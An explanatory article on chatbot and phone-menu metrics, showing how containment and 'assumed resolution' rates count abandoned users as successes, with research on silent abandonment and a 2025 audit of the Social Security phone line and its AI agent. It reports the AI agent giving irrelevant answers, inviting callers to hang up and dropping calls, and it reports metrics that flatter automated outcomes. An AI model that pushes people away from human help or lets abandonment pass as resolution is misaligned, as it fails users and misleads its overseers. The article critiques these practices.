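# When user abandonment counts as success in assistant metrics

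## What containment, deflection and resolution rates count

Many companies and public agencies use an automated assistant that answers some of the public's questions and transfers other conversations to a human agent. It may be a website chatbot or an interactive voice response (IVR) system, which people operate by phone keypad or speech. Managers judge how well the assistant works mostly by four percentages: the containment rate, the deflection rate, the resolution rate and the rate of first-contact resolution. These count different things, and they differ most in how they treat abandonment, which means leaving before the problem is solved.

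### The four rates

The containment rate is the share of conversations that end inside the automated system without a transfer to a human:

containment rate = conversations that end without a transfer ÷ all conversations

OpsDog, which sells business metrics, defines a phone system's containment rate in *IVR/VRU Containment Rate* as the share of incoming calls that the system handles completely, with no help from a live representative. "Handles completely" is loose, whereas the 2017 edition counts only calls in which the customer finished the task they had in mind, such as paying a bill. Under that stricter rule, a caller who hangs up halfway through a menu does not count as contained. But a business using this rule has to know what each caller wanted and whether they got it, while the looser rule requires only a log of transfers.

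Deflection is a request for help that never becomes a contact with a human agent:

deflection rate = requests that never reach a human agent ÷ all requests

Microsoft's guidance for people who build chatbots defines the deflection rate more strictly, as the percentage of requests completed by self-service "that live representatives would otherwise handle". Logs can't show whether a user would otherwise have contacted a representative, and some would not have. Microsoft adds that each organisation defines the rate in its own way. Microsoft's *Bot dashboard*, which documents a reporting screen in the company's customer-service software, gives a definition that a computer can apply, counting a conversation as deflected if the bot resolves it or the user abandons it midway. Deflected and transferred conversations then add up to the total, so the deflection and containment rates are the same.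 Another Microsoft page about that software also adds deflected and transferred conversations to get the total, but it describes the deflected ones as "resolved by the bot", which matches the dashboard definition only if no user leaves without being helped.

The resolution rate, or resolution without transfer, is meant to measure help:

resolution rate = conversations in which the assistant solves the problem ÷ all conversations

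Recorded resolution rates can include sessions in which the user never said the problem was solved. Chatbots made with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building them, can end by asking "Did that answer your question?" The session is recorded as resolved if the user says yes or doesn't answer. Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agent effectiveness* calls these two cases "resolved confirmed" and "resolved implied", or, more plainly, confirmed and assumed resolutions. In the newer chatbots, which use generative AI to plan their steps, a session that times out counts as an assumed resolution unless a plan is still waiting for the user's input. Intercom, another software company, bills its clients for assumed resolutions. The denominator can vary too. Microsoft's rate for an individual bot leaves out sessions in which the user never really engaged with it. Microsoft's *Analytics considerations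 for Copilot Studio vs Dynamics 365 Omnichannel* explains that two dashboards can also count the same conversation differently, because one may split it into several sessions.

First-contact resolution is older and applies to human agents as well. Atlassian, which sells service-desk software, gives the usual formula:

first-contact resolution = issues resolved on the first contact ÷ all issues × 100

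It is hard to know which issues those were. Many contact centres look for repeat contacts and treat their absence as success. Call Centre Helper's *The Difference Between Measuring Repeat Contacts and First Contact Resolution* objects that a customer who calls again may be calling about something else, and recommends asking customers directly, preferably after a few days. The method can also err the other way and overcount resolutions, because a customer who gives up does not call back and is counted the same as one whose problem was solved on the first contact.

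The abandonment rate, which contact centres also track, often misses these people. In Microsoft's conversation metrics, a conversation counts as abandoned only if the customer was being passed to a human and left before a representative accepted, so conversations that ended with the chatbot are excluded. Copilot Studio has a separate abandonment figure for chatbot sessions, but a session counts as "resolved" if the user ignores the closing question.

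### Why companies want containment

A contained conversation uses no agent time. In *Benchmarks to Assess Your Customer Service Costs*, Moncus (2024), an analyst at Gartner, which sells research to executives, puts the median cost of a contact at $1.84 for self-service and $13.50 for channels with a human agent. Older figures from Gartner (2019) were $0.10 and $8.01, and Microsoft gives about $0.50 and $5 to $10. The ratio ranges from about seven to one to eighty to one, so the estimates must include different things, but the human is much more expensive in all of them.

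Microsoft's 50-cent figure is the price of a session that resolves the customer's request. A session in which the customer gives up costs roughly the same and also avoids the phone call.

### The arithmetic

Every conversation can go into one of three groups. Let R be the share that the assistant resolves, A the share that people abandon while they are still with the assistant, and T the share that it transfers. Someone who is transferred and then hangs up in the queue belongs to T. The three shares cover everything, so

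R + A + T = 1

containment = R + A = 1 − T

Containment therefore depends only on T. If T falls by one percentage point, containment rises by one point, whether those people moved into R or A.

In an invented example, an assistant resolves 450 of 1,000 conversations, people abandon 300, and 250 go to a human agent. Containment is 75% and resolution by the assistant is 45%. Human agents solve 90% of the transfers they get. The company then hides the button for reaching a human, and 100 people who would have used it give up. For comparison, the last column of the table shows the results if the company instead leaves the button alone and improves the assistant so that it solves those 100 people's problems.

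| Invented example, per 1,000 conversations | Before | Button hidden | Assistant improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved by the assistant | 450 | 450 | 550 |
| Abandoned | 300 | 400 | 300 |
| Transferred to a human | 250 | 150 | 150 |
| Containment rate | 75% | 85% | 85% |
| Resolution by the assistant | 45% | 45% | 55% |
| People helped, by assistant or human | 675 | 585 | 685 |

Hiding the button and improving the assistant each raise containment to 85% and, at the median cost in Moncus's benchmarks, save $1,350 in agents' time. But hiding the button reduces the number of people whose problems are solved by 90, while improving the assistant increases it by 10.

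If human agents solve a share h of transfers, the share of people helped is R + hT. Moving a small share d of conversations from transferred (T) to abandoned (A) lowers it by hd, while moving the same share from transferred to resolved (R) raises it by (1 − h)d. When human agents solve most transfers, keeping people away from them can therefore raise the share helped only a little but lower it a lot. The containment rate does not show this difference.

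Containment is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome that matters. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a proxy tends to stop tracking the outcome once people make it a target. Containment is prone to this because hiding the button that connects users to a human agent takes much less work than improving the assistant.

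Practitioners know about the problem. Manning's *Planning for improvement*, a chapter in a handbook on conversational AI, warns against treating every contained call as a success and every transfer as a failure. It recommends counting automated resolutions and intentional transfers as successes, counting abandonment and unplanned escalation as failures, and putting people who hang up or demand a human straight away in a separate category. An intentional transfer is one that the company's rules call for, such as Microsoft's example of a customer who wants to send more than $25,000 to a third party. A company that uses this scheme still has to find out which users abandoned the conversation and which were satisfied.

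### Keeping people who ask for a human

Few companies would need to hide the button outright, because they can lower T in gentler ways. Manning's *Reducing opt-outs*, from the same handbook, uses "opt out" for a user's attempt to leave the automated system, often to reach a human. On the phone, people also call this "zeroing out", because callers press zero for an operator. According to the chapter, too many opt-outs can ruin the business case for a chatbot.

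Opt-out retention means keeping people in the automated system after they ask for a human. In the version the chapter recommends, the assistant first asks what the person needs. If it can handle the request, it offers to do so and may add an incentive. If it understands the request but cannot handle it, it sends the person to the right human queue. If it does not understand the request, it sends them to a general human queue.

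*Boosting Chatbot ROI* (2024), a tutorial from the communications software company Vonage, shows a blunter version for the phone line of an imaginary pizza shop. The first two times a caller asks for a human, the system suggests that the virtual assistant can help and asks again what the caller wants. It transfers the caller on the third request in a row. Callers who open with something vague, like "pizza question", are refused once instead of twice, and callers who have already finished a task with the assistant are transferred the first time they ask. Vonage says the method has cut requests for an agent by up to 30% in real use.

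Doing this has some merit, because some people who are used to bad phone menus ask for a human by reflex, even when the queue is long and the assistant could have served them at once. Gartner's *Self-Service Customer Service* reports that 53% of surveyed customers go straight to an agent, and only 20% said they did so because they thought no self-service was available. Most therefore had some other reason, which for some may have been little more than habit. But the handbook also lists reasons for asking early that are not reflex, including sensitive matters, accessibility, language and a belief that the problem is too complex for a machine.

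As a rough test, the formula R + hT implies that a retention flow increases the number of people helped only if the assistant goes on to solve more than a share h of the conversations that the flow diverts from human agents. In the invented example, h is 90%, which is a very high threshold. The threshold is lower when transferred callers get poor service. If a third of them hang up on hold, h falls to 60%. Retention is easiest to defend for simple requests at busy times, such as checking a rewards balance, and much harder to defend for a disputed bill.

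Published results do not settle whether real systems pass this test. Manning's *Reducing opt-outs* includes a case study of a utility company where a set of such techniques retained 38% of the people who immediately asked for a human and whose requests the assistant could handle. Completion rose from 27% to 30%. The two figures have different bases, so subtracting one from the other does not show how many of the retained people finished and how many gave up. Vonage has no count of callers who hung up between the first request and the third, so a 30% fall in requests for an agent could mean that callers got quick answers or that they lost patience.

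In an interview that Gartner (2026) published in August, the analyst Eric Keller said that customers forced through several failed AI attempts before reaching a person are less likely to use the tool again. In the survey behind the interview, 87% of 3,566 customers called the option of reaching a human essential. Even the handbook says to transfer customers who insist on speaking to a person.

### Silence as a sign of success

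Users who leave without saying anything have often got what they needed. Someone who asks a chatbot for a shop's opening hours reads the answer and closes the window, and has no reason to fill in a survey first. If a company counted every silent exit as a failure, an excellent assistant for simple questions would look useless. The figure of 300 abandonments in the invented example is an assumption. A real company would see only the 750 contained conversations, and would need a statistical estimate or a follow-up survey to work out how many were abandoned.

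Some people may also leave and solve the problem elsewhere. Gartner (2026) reported in July that customers are about three times more likely to use outside AI tools, such as ChatGPT, than a company's own chatbot for a service problem. Some people who leave silently presumably get their answer from those tools rather than from the company's assistant, though Gartner does not draw this inference.

Customer surveys make it doubtful that a customer's silence nearly always means success. In 2019, Gartner found that only 9% of customers reported solving their issues completely through self-service. Gartner (2020) put the figure at 13%. In a December 2023 survey of 5,728 customers, 73% used self-service at some point, but it fully resolved only 14% of issues (Gartner, 2024). Even among issues that customers called "very simple", it fully resolved only 36%.

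The other 86% did not necessarily give up, since everyone outside the 13% in the 2020 survey dealt with a service representative at some stage. Containment rates can miss this later contact. If someone leaves a chatbot and phones an hour later, the company records a contained conversation in the chatbot's log and a new call in the phone centre's, so it counts a saving it never made. The surveys cover websites and apps as well as chatbots, and the latest of these figures predates the assistants that companies are installing now. Those assistants may well do better, as half the customers in the 2026 survey said that generative AI makes dealing with companies easier.

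In *What Successful Organizations Get Right About Self-Service* (Rendelman and McIntosh, 2024), customer service leaders report an average self-service resolution rate of 41%, compared with 14% reported by customers. The two numbers come from different surveys and may rest on different definitions, so the gap does not measure hidden abandonment. It is consistent, though, with companies counting a customer's silence as success.

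How strongly a silent exit suggests resolution probably depends on the customer's issue. Among customers who had used a chatbot at some stage, Gartner (2023) found that 58% of returns and cancellations were resolved, against 17% of billing disputes. Gartner credits the chatbots with these resolutions, though a human may have finished the job in some cases, and a survey of 497 people is small for splitting by type of issue. Still, the difference is large, so a company that counts every silent exit as a resolution seems much more likely to be wrong about a billing dispute than about a return.

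## Text chat and phone menus: estimating how many people left without help

Logs alone can't show how many silent customers gave up, but researchers have estimated the number by reading transcripts and measuring how long calls last. *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed estimate, for customers who queue to chat by text with a human agent on a company's website or app. Some of these customers lose patience and leave without closing the chat window. They keep their place in the queue, so an agent eventually writes to someone who has gone.

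### Four kinds of conversation

Castellanos and colleagues sort conversations by what the customer did before and after an agent joined.

| Type | What happens | Customer's messages after an agent joins |
|---|---|---|
| Served | The customer waits, an agent joins, and the two write back and forth | One or more |
| Known abandonment | The customer closes the chat while waiting | No agent joins |
| Served with one exchange | The customer writes a question while waiting, an agent answers it, and the customer writes nothing more | None |
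| Silent abandonment | The customer writes a question while waiting and leaves with the chat still open, and an agent replies to nobody | None |

Timestamps cannot separate the last two types. In both, the customer sends a question, an agent joins and writes something, and the customer stays silent until the agent or the software closes the chat. Somebody has to read the messages to tell whether the agent's reply helped a customer who didn't say thank you or came after the customer had left. Until then, the conversation is an uncertain case.

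To the researchers' knowledge, all companies count the uncertain cases as served, which makes their service look better than it is. This is an impression rather than a survey finding, but an informed one, since the researchers' data came from LivePerson, which supplies contact-centre software to many large companies.

### Missing data and censored data

The uncertain cases cause two statistical problems. One is missing data, because the company does not know whether the person left. The other is censoring, which means knowing only that a value lies above or below some limit. If a customer left silently, the company does not know when they left, so it cannot tell how long they were willing to wait.

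Suppose an agent joins a chat after ten minutes. If the customer is still there, their patience was at least ten minutes, and the observation is right-censored. If the customer has already left without closing the window, their patience was less than ten minutes, and the observation is left-censored. A customer's exact patience is known only if they close the window while waiting.

Phone queues mostly have right-censoring, because the system can record when a caller hangs up. Right-censoring alone can distort estimates. In the records of a large US bank used in *Dynamic Skill-Based Routing for Call Centers with Transfers* (2026), fewer than 3% of calls end in abandonment, so for nearly all calls the bank has only a lower limit on the caller's patience. Hospital emergency departments also have left-censoring, because when a nurse calls a name and nobody answers, the hospital learns that the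 patient has left, but not when. In an uncertain chat, the company does not know which type of censoring applies, so a ten-minute wait could be either a lower or an upper limit on the customer's patience.

Some people leave no record because they see how long the wait is and never join the queue. *Estimating Customer Impatience in a Service System With Unobserved Balking* (Inoue, Ravner and Mandjes) presents a separate method for estimating patience when these people are missing from the data.

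### How many of the silent customers had left

Castellanos and colleagues first looked at timestamps from 17 Western companies, which each handled from about 23,000 to more than 740,000 conversations a month. Uncertain cases ranged from 3% to 70% of a company's conversations and averaged 22%. Known abandonment ranged from 0.1% to 10.1%.

The paper's abstract presents the range of 3% to 70% as the share of customers who "abandon silently". It is really an upper bound, as the body of the paper explains, because agents did serve some of the people in the uncertain cases. To find out how many, the researchers needed transcripts, which they had for one US telecommunications company. It had 331,587 usable conversations in May 2017, of which 5.1% were known abandonments and 24.4% were uncertain. The researchers then built a text classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories:

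1. They read a random sample of 650 uncertain conversations in full, and labelled 308 as silent abandonment and 342 as served with one exchange.
2. They turned each conversation into a list of numbers. Some were timings, such as the wait in the queue. Others were word counts, for the 50 agent words and 50 customer words most closely associated with the labels.
3. They trained several types of classifier on 412 of the conversations and compared them on another 138. They chose a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates two groups of examples. Given one abandoned and one served conversation, it scores the abandoned one higher about 85% of the time.
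4. They set the cut-off score at 0.47, which gave the best balance between the two kinds of error. At that score the classifier caught 85% of the silent abandonments and correctly cleared 76% of the served customers.
5. They tested it on the remaining 100 labelled conversations, where it was right 91% of the time, and then ran it on all the uncertain conversations from that month.

The final classifier uses nine features. Four measure the length of the agent's messages, how long the agent spent writing them, how long the customer waited, and how long the chat stayed open after the agent arrived. The other five are particular words, four from agents and one from customers. The researchers could not publish the words because of the company's privacy rules, but they say that people who left silently had typically written with some urgency.

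The classifier labelled 51.8% of the uncertain conversations as silent abandonment. These make up 12.6% of all conversations and 71.3% of all abandonment. Counting them raises the abandonment rate from the company's figure of 5.1% to 17.7%.

These numbers are probably slightly too high. When the researchers read 650 conversations themselves, they found silent abandonment in 308 (47%), and a classifier with the error rates in step 4 should overcount by about the difference. Using 47% instead gives silent abandonment in about 11.6% of all conversations, still more than twice the known abandonment.

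A more serious doubt is about the labels, because a reader decided from the transcript whether a silent person had received service, and nobody asked the customers. The 17.7% also leaves out anyone who reached an agent but still went away without help. The study covers only people who left the queue, so someone who exchanged ten messages with an agent and then gave up counts as served.

Some companies do not let customers write anything until an agent joins. This removes most of the ambiguity, because a customer who never replies to the agent has not been served. *Silent Abandonment in Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and Goldberg, 2023), an earlier version of the research, covers 33 such companies. Silent abandonment was between 3% and 59% of their conversations, and on average it made up slightly more than two-thirds of all abandonment. These figures are stronger evidence that the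 problem is common than the range of 3% to 70%, because they are not upper bounds. Companies differ widely, and at a transport company that the researchers examined closely, silent abandonment was only 5.2% of conversations and 27.4% of abandonment.

### What silent abandonment costs the company

Agents at the telecommunications company handled about four chats at a time. When a customer did not respond, company policy required the agent to send at least two more messages, at least ten minutes apart. If the agent didn't then close the chat, the software closed it after two hours of inactivity. An abandoned chat therefore took up one of the agent's slots for 134 minutes on average, 20 before the agent's last message and 114 after it.

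Castellanos and colleagues calculate that abandoned chats used 15.3% of the agents' total slot time. At an average US chat agent's salary of $35,664 a year, this is a loss of $5,457 per agent per year.

The result depends heavily on counting an idle open chat as a full slot. Only 3.2% of agents' messages went to people who had left. Excluding the time after the last message for every type of conversation lowers the result from 15.3% to about 6%, and the cost to roughly $2,100. The higher figure is reasonable if open chats stop the software from giving an agent new customers, but much of the loss then comes from the two-hour closing rule, which the company could change.

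Even at the lower figure, silent abandonment wastes paid staff time, which gives a company a reason to look for it. That reason mostly disappears with an automated assistant, because an idle chatbot session doesn't take up staff time.

Trying to identify customers who have left can also harm those who are still waiting. Castellanos and colleagues suggest that a company could predict which customers in the queue have probably gone. It could then have a bot check on those customers first, count each of them as half a customer when assigning work, or leave them until a quiet period. They concede that the last option may seem unfair to people who are still waiting. Their first attempt at such a prediction scored 0.69 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, so postponing service based on it would delay many people who are still there. Time already spent in the queue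 is one of the prediction's inputs, so a long wait could itself push someone further back.

### Estimating patience

Companies use estimates of customers' patience to decide how many agents they need, so a company that overestimates patience will hire too few. The classifier can label someone as having left but cannot determine when they did, so the researchers estimated patience with an expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, a standard method for fitting a model to incomplete data. It alternates between using probabilities to fill in the missing data and re-estimating the model from the result.

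The model has three unknowns. Customers lose patience at a rate θ, so that average patience is 1/θ. Agents become available at a rate γ. A customer who leaves closes the window with probability q. If U is the time on record, the likelihood of each outcome is:

served: e^(−θU) × γe^(−γU)

known abandonment: q × θe^(−θU) × e^(−γU)

silent abandonment: (1 − q) × (1 − e^(−θU)) × γe^(−γU)

The first line is the probability that the customer's patience lasted at least until U, multiplied by the probability density of an agent arriving at U. The second line covers a customer whose patience ran out at U, before any agent came, and who closed the window. The third covers a customer whose patience ran out at some unknown time before the agent arrived at U, and who left the window open.

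The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It starts by giving each uncertain conversation a random probability of being a silent abandonment, and makes a first estimate of θ, γ and q.
2. In the expectation step, it gives each uncertain conversation a new probability, 1 − e^(−θU). This is the chance, under the current estimate, that the customer's patience ran out before the agent came. The conversation counts as silent abandonment to that extent and as served for the rest.
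3. In the maximization step, it finds the values of θ, γ and q that make the whole weighted set of records most likely. The new q, for example, is the number of known abandonments divided by the number of known and silent abandonments together.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the values almost stop changing.

If average patience is 81 minutes, the estimated probability that a customer left silently is 12% when the agent came after 10 minutes and 52% when the agent came after an hour.

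The researchers had no direct measurement of patience, so they used a sample of 2,500 conversations as a reference. The sample included the 650 conversations they had labelled by hand, which left no uncertain cases in it. They then compared several ways of treating the uncertain cases in the full data.

| How the uncertain cases are treated | Estimated average patience |
|---|---|
| All served, using a standard call-centre method | 166 minutes |
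| All left exactly when the agent joined | 28 minutes |
| All left at some time before the agent joined | 13 minutes |
| Sorted by the text classifier | 69 minutes |
| Weighted by the EM algorithm | 81 minutes |
| Reference sample, labelled by hand | 82 minutes |

Castellanos and colleagues say many companies now use the method in the first row, which makes customers look twice as patient as they do in the hand-labelled sample. Assuming instead that everyone in the uncertain cases had left produces an even larger proportional error.

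An average patience of 81 minutes seems long compared with an average wait of about 8 minutes. The researchers suggest that customers were patient because the company sent an automatic message telling them to get on with their day while they waited, many had used the service before and knew what to expect, and they could write while they queued. But few customers waited close to 81 minutes. The researchers estimated the figure by assuming that patience follows an exponential curve, which extends the pattern of short waits to long ones that the company rarely observed.

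The close match with the reference sample is also weaker evidence for the algorithm than it appears. Customers in uncertain conversations waited under 20 minutes on average. With an average patience of 81 minutes, the formula in step 2 counts at most about a fifth of these conversations as silent abandonment, while people who read the transcripts put the share at 47%. The formula is based only on the length of the wait and doesn't account for how often served customers fall silent, which may explain the difference. The algorithm therefore can't replace reading transcripts when a company wants to know how many people left.

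Customers who wrote more than one word while they waited were about 2.9 times as patient as those who wrote one word or none, and patience rose steadily with the number of words. A company could make silent abandonment easier to count by not letting customers write in the queue, but in the researchers' queueing model this would raise abandonment at the telecommunications company from 17.2% to 46.7%. That estimate assumes that writing makes people more patient, but patient people, or people with more at stake, may simply write more. The researchers recommend a randomised test to find out.

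### Phone menus

Phone menus have the same ambiguity but leave no text to read. In a 2019 Technion working paper, Carmeli and colleagues used call lengths to estimate that 17% of customers abandoned the interactive voice response (IVR) system. Castellanos and colleagues describe this group as customers whose self-service was unsuccessful.

The approach goes back to thesis work presented by Carmeli (2014), based on 14 months of records from a medium-sized bank. In 61.6% of 45 million calls to the bank's phone menu, callers never asked for an agent, so the bank could have reported a containment rate of about 62%. In about 10% of calls, callers did nothing in the menu except identify themselves.

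Carmeli then looked at how long callers spent in each of the menu's services. In one service, which read out recent activity in a current account, some visits clustered around the length of the recording, as they would if callers had listened to it, and another group lasted only a few seconds. Carmeli fitted a mixture of distributions, which treats the distribution of durations as the sum of several overlapping curves and estimates each curve's average and share of the visits.

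The fit for this service has six curves. Two average about 2 and 4 seconds and together cover 13% of visits. The other four average between 24 and 96 seconds. Nobody can learn much about their account in 4 seconds, so the two short curves represent failed visits. This agrees with Carmeli's 87% success rate for the service. Across the eight services analyzed, success rates ranged from 60% for transfers between accounts to 91.5% for credit card vouchers.

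The method needs no recordings and can cover millions of calls, but it can count a visit as failed when the caller pressed the wrong key, went back and found what they wanted. A service's failure rate can therefore exceed the share of callers who give up. The method can also miss failures, because it detects people who leave too early to have been helped but counts those who listened to everything and still had no answer as successes. Callers worn down by a long menu are likely to be in the second group. Carmeli's list of open questions included "How does one recognize an abandonment from self-service when 'seeing' one?"

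An older approach was to listen to the calls. Bernhard Suhm and Patrick Peterson described their version in *A Data-Driven Methodology for Evaluating and Optimizing Call Center IVRs* (2002) and returned to it in *Call browser* (2009). In a patent they filed with colleagues in 2002, *System and method for assessing a call center*, the first step is to record whole calls, including any conversation with an agent. An analyst then writes down the sequence of events in each call and checks what information, if any, the caller got from the menu. In a cheaper version, someone listens to live calls and fills in a form.

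Peterson and Suhm (2005), in *Apparatus and method for quantifying an automation benefit*, turn the results into a measure of savings:

automation benefit = share of calls involving a task in which the menu completed it × agent time the task would have taken

Suppose the menu gives a balance to 40% of the callers who want one, and an agent would need 60 seconds to provide it. The benefit is an average of 24 seconds of agent time per balance call. A caller who hangs up without the balance adds nothing to this figure but still counts toward the containment rate.

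In Carmeli's summary of Suhm and Peterson's work, 30% of callers finished in the phone menu but only 1.6% did so successfully. It is unclear from the summary whether the 1.6% is a share of all callers or of the 30%. If it is a share of all callers, which is the more generous reading, about one in 19 of those who finished in the menu got what they wanted. The result comes from touch-tone menus of more than twenty years ago, and Carmeli's much higher success rates suggest that it was not typical of later ones.

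### From queues to AI assistants

The telecommunications company's chat agents were all human, and the customers who left silently had grown tired of waiting for one. An AI assistant usually answers within seconds, so people who give up on it do so because its answers don't help them. The company's silent abandonment rate of 12.6% of conversations therefore can't be used to estimate the rate for AI assistants, which could be far lower or far higher.

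The study is more relevant to what happens after an assistant transfers a customer to a text queue. That customer is in the same position as the customers in the study, and may leave without closing the window. If the company then counts the customer as served, it overestimates how many transferred customers its agents help.

The ambiguity in the records does carry over to AI assistants, because the timestamps are the same whether the last reply solved the problem or made the customer give up. Reading the transcript may also help less than it did in the chat study, where an agent's unanswered questions were a clue that the customer had left. An assistant's last message is often a complete answer that needs no reply, so the reader has to judge whether it was correct and whether it was what the customer needed. Castellanos and colleagues suggest that a language model could improve on their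 classifier, and current models would surely read transcripts better than a program that relies on five words. But a transcript ends when the customer stops writing, so finding out what they did next requires other evidence, such as their later calls or a reply to a follow-up message asking whether the problem is solved.

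## The US Social Security phone line in 2025

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays retirement, survivors' and disability benefits to about 75 million people. Callers to its national 800 number first reach an interactive voice response (IVR) system and can then ask for an employee. In July 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, who doubted the agency's reported waiting times, asked the SSA Office of the Inspector General for an audit. *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), the resulting report, covers fiscal year 2025, from October 2024 to September 2025. An appendix explains how the agency decided whether an automated call had succeeded.

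### How the agency counted calls

The line received about 93.5 million calls in 2025. The agency counted 67.8 million of them as served, about 33 million by staff and 34.7 million by automation. About 25 million ended without service.

| How the call ended | Calls in fiscal 2025 | Counted as served |
|---|---|---|
| Automation handled it | 34.7 million | Yes |
| An employee called back | 23.8 million | Yes |
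| An employee answered after a wait on hold | 9.3 million | Yes |
| Abandoned in the queue | 21.3 million | No |
| Busy message | About 3 million | No |
| Abandoned in the IVR | 3.8 million (May to September only) | No |

The rows add up to almost 96 million, more than the line received, and the auditors do not explain the difference. The figures count calls, although the auditors often write "callers". Someone who phones four times about one problem can be counted four times, possibly as served each time.

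"Abandoned in the queue" includes people who hung up on hold, people who did not answer any of three callback attempts, and people the agency never called back. The agency cancels any callbacks it has not made by the end of each day. The audit has no breakdown of the 21.3 million callers, so it is unclear how many gave up and how many were still waiting for a call.

The rule for automated calls is much more generous to the agency. A call counted as handled if the system logged at least one response or completed task and did not route the caller to an employee. It counted as abandoned in the IVR only if the caller hung up before either had happened. It is unclear from the audit whether a "response" comes from the caller or the system, but under either reading, a call could count as handled if the caller asked a question, heard an irrelevant answer and hung up. This would be an assumed resolution,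 like a chatbot session in which the user ignores the closing question.

Twenty years earlier, the figures for the same phone line used a stricter test. *Additional Actions Needed in Ongoing Efforts to Improve 800-Number Service* (2005), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that callers abandoned nearly half of calls to the automated menus in fiscal 2004 without completing a transaction. Some of those calls would presumably have counted as served under the 2025 rule.

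### The AI phone agent

In April 2025 the agency added an AI agent to the phone line. It greets callers by asking how it can help. According to the auditors, it can answer 74 frequently asked questions. Callers can say "agent" to ask for a person.

AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service* describes about 25 test calls by AARP, an organisation for older Americans. In one, the caller asked how to estimate a Social Security benefit. The bot recommended the agency's website in general terms and told the caller to "feel free to hang up" if finished. When the caller repeated the question, the bot explained that people could get estimates and apply for benefits online, then gave the same invitation. A caller who hung up after the first answer would have had no estimate and no instructions for getting one, but the call would have met the rule for a served call.

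Kristen Dama, a legal-aid lawyer in Philadelphia, told AARP about a client who asked whether the agency had processed a request to reconsider an overpayment. The bot replied with information about a railroad retirement programme and domestic partnerships. Other clients said the bot hung up on them once it treated their question as answered. The agency has no metric for dropped calls, and because these callers had received a response, their calls could also count as served.

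KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* gives a similar account from John McGing, a former SSA employee who called on behalf of his son. McGing wanted to know how to prevent overpayments that the government might later reclaim, but the bot gave stock answers to other questions until it seemed to malfunction and transferred him to an employee. Marcela Escobar-Alava, the agency's chief information officer under President Biden, said staff had worked on such a bot but wanted to clean up its policy data before releasing it.

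These accounts show that the bot could fail in ways the agency's count would miss, but they don't show how often. People with difficult cases are more likely to talk to a lawyer or a reporter, and AARP says its test was not scientific. Many other callers want something simple, such as a form or the address of a field office, and may hang up satisfied after one answer. Dama also said the bot had improved dramatically since its launch.

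### No survey of automated calls

In fiscal 2025, 87% of callers who answered a survey after their call said the agency had resolved their issue on the first contact. Callers who dealt only with automation could not take this survey. They could leave feedback on the agency's website, but that form covers every service channel, so it does not give a resolution rate for automated calls. The 87% therefore excludes the 34.7 million calls in the table's first row and everyone who gave up before reaching an employee.

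The agency nevertheless began to describe these calls as resolved. In the summer of 2025, The Washington Post reported that about 90% of callers used a callback or automated self-service. In a letter to Congress that November, Commissioner Frank Bisignano (2025) wrote that nearly 90% of calls "are now resolved via self-service or convenient callbacks". In the audit's annual figures, callbacks and automated calls make up 86% of the calls counted as served, but only 63% of all calls received.

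A simple calculation shows how much depends on the missing evidence. If p is the share of automated calls that really helped the caller, and every call answered by staff counts as help, then in millions of calls:

share of calls served = (33.1 + 34.7p) ÷ 93.5

The agency served 73% of calls if every automated call helped, 54% if half did, and 35% if none did. These three scenarios are illustrations, and nothing in the audit suggests which is closest to the truth. The agency could probably find out how many automated calls helped, because it told the auditors that it routinely reviews transcripts of them.

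### Responses counted as calls

Until April 2025 the agency counted automated responses instead of calls. If a caller asked about replacing a Social Security card and then about the location of a field office, the agency recorded two calls. The auditors say it reported accurate automation figures for May to September, after it changed the method.

Most of the year's automated calls came before that. A table the Social Security Administration sent to Congress in 2026 lists 24.7 million self-service calls for October 2024 to April 2025, or 42% of calls received. Subtracting these from the annual totals leaves about 10 million for May to September, or 29% of calls. This drop would be expected if the earlier figure was too high, and an overcount might also explain why the rows in the table above add up to too much. But the mix of calls also changed. A new law affecting the benefits of more than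 3 million people brought a surge of calls early in 2025, and many of those callers may have had simple questions.

The overcount affects the claim that the agency served 65% more callers than in 2024. In the first seven months of fiscal 2025, the agency counted 19.1 million more calls as served than in the same months a year earlier, and self-service made up 94% of the increase. The 2024 baseline is also doubtful, because the auditors put automated calls in fiscal 2024 at about 300,000 a month, while the table sent to Congress implies nearly a million a month for October to April. The auditors did not check the 2024 data.

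The figures from May onwards are more reliable and suggest that callers often gave up, even under the narrow definition. In those five months, they abandoned 3.8 million calls in the IVR, while automation handled about 10 million. So in more than a quarter of the calls that ended in the automated system, the caller left without any recorded response or completed task.

### Waiting times and the public website

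The agency's main measure of wait time is the average speed of answer, which was 15 minutes for the year. When the expected wait is more than five minutes, callers can choose a callback. The agency records those who accept the first offer as having waited zero minutes, although they waited 109 minutes on average to be called back. People who stayed on the line until an employee answered waited 59 minutes on average, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*.

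Counting callbacks as zero-minute waits explains almost all of the difference between 15 minutes and 59. If 9.3 million people wait 59 minutes and 23.8 million wait zero, the average is about 17 minutes. With the real callback times, it is about 95 minutes. That figure overstates the burden, because waiting for a callback is less tiring than listening to hold music, but it better reflects how long people went without an answer.

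The average speed of answer also leaves out the waits of callers who hung up before being answered. In March 2025, those callers had waited 38 minutes on average.

In March 2025 the agency's public website showed average hold and callback times. In July the agency removed all its phone metrics except the average speed of answer, the number and percentage of calls handled by automation, the total number of customers served, and the percentage of calls answered within certain times. Some removals may have come earlier, since *How long will you wait for Social Security help?*, a June 2025 news article, reports that 34 real-time metrics were already gone. KFF Health News reported that Bisignano told lawmakers the waiting times were "discouraging" and might put people off calling. That worry is reasonable, but the agency could have addressed it by showing when waits were shortest. Instead, it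 kept the counts of calls handled by automation and customers served, both of which can include people who hang up after one useless answer.

### What "accurate" covered

The auditors concluded that the agency's published phone metrics were accurate. They recalculated the monthly figures from the phone platform's data, tested the formulas, and compared the numbers on the website with those in the agency's system. This is good evidence that the agency applied its definitions correctly and did not invent its results. But they did not audit the platform itself or review calls made directly to field offices, and they describe no test of whether automated answers were correct or callers got what they needed.

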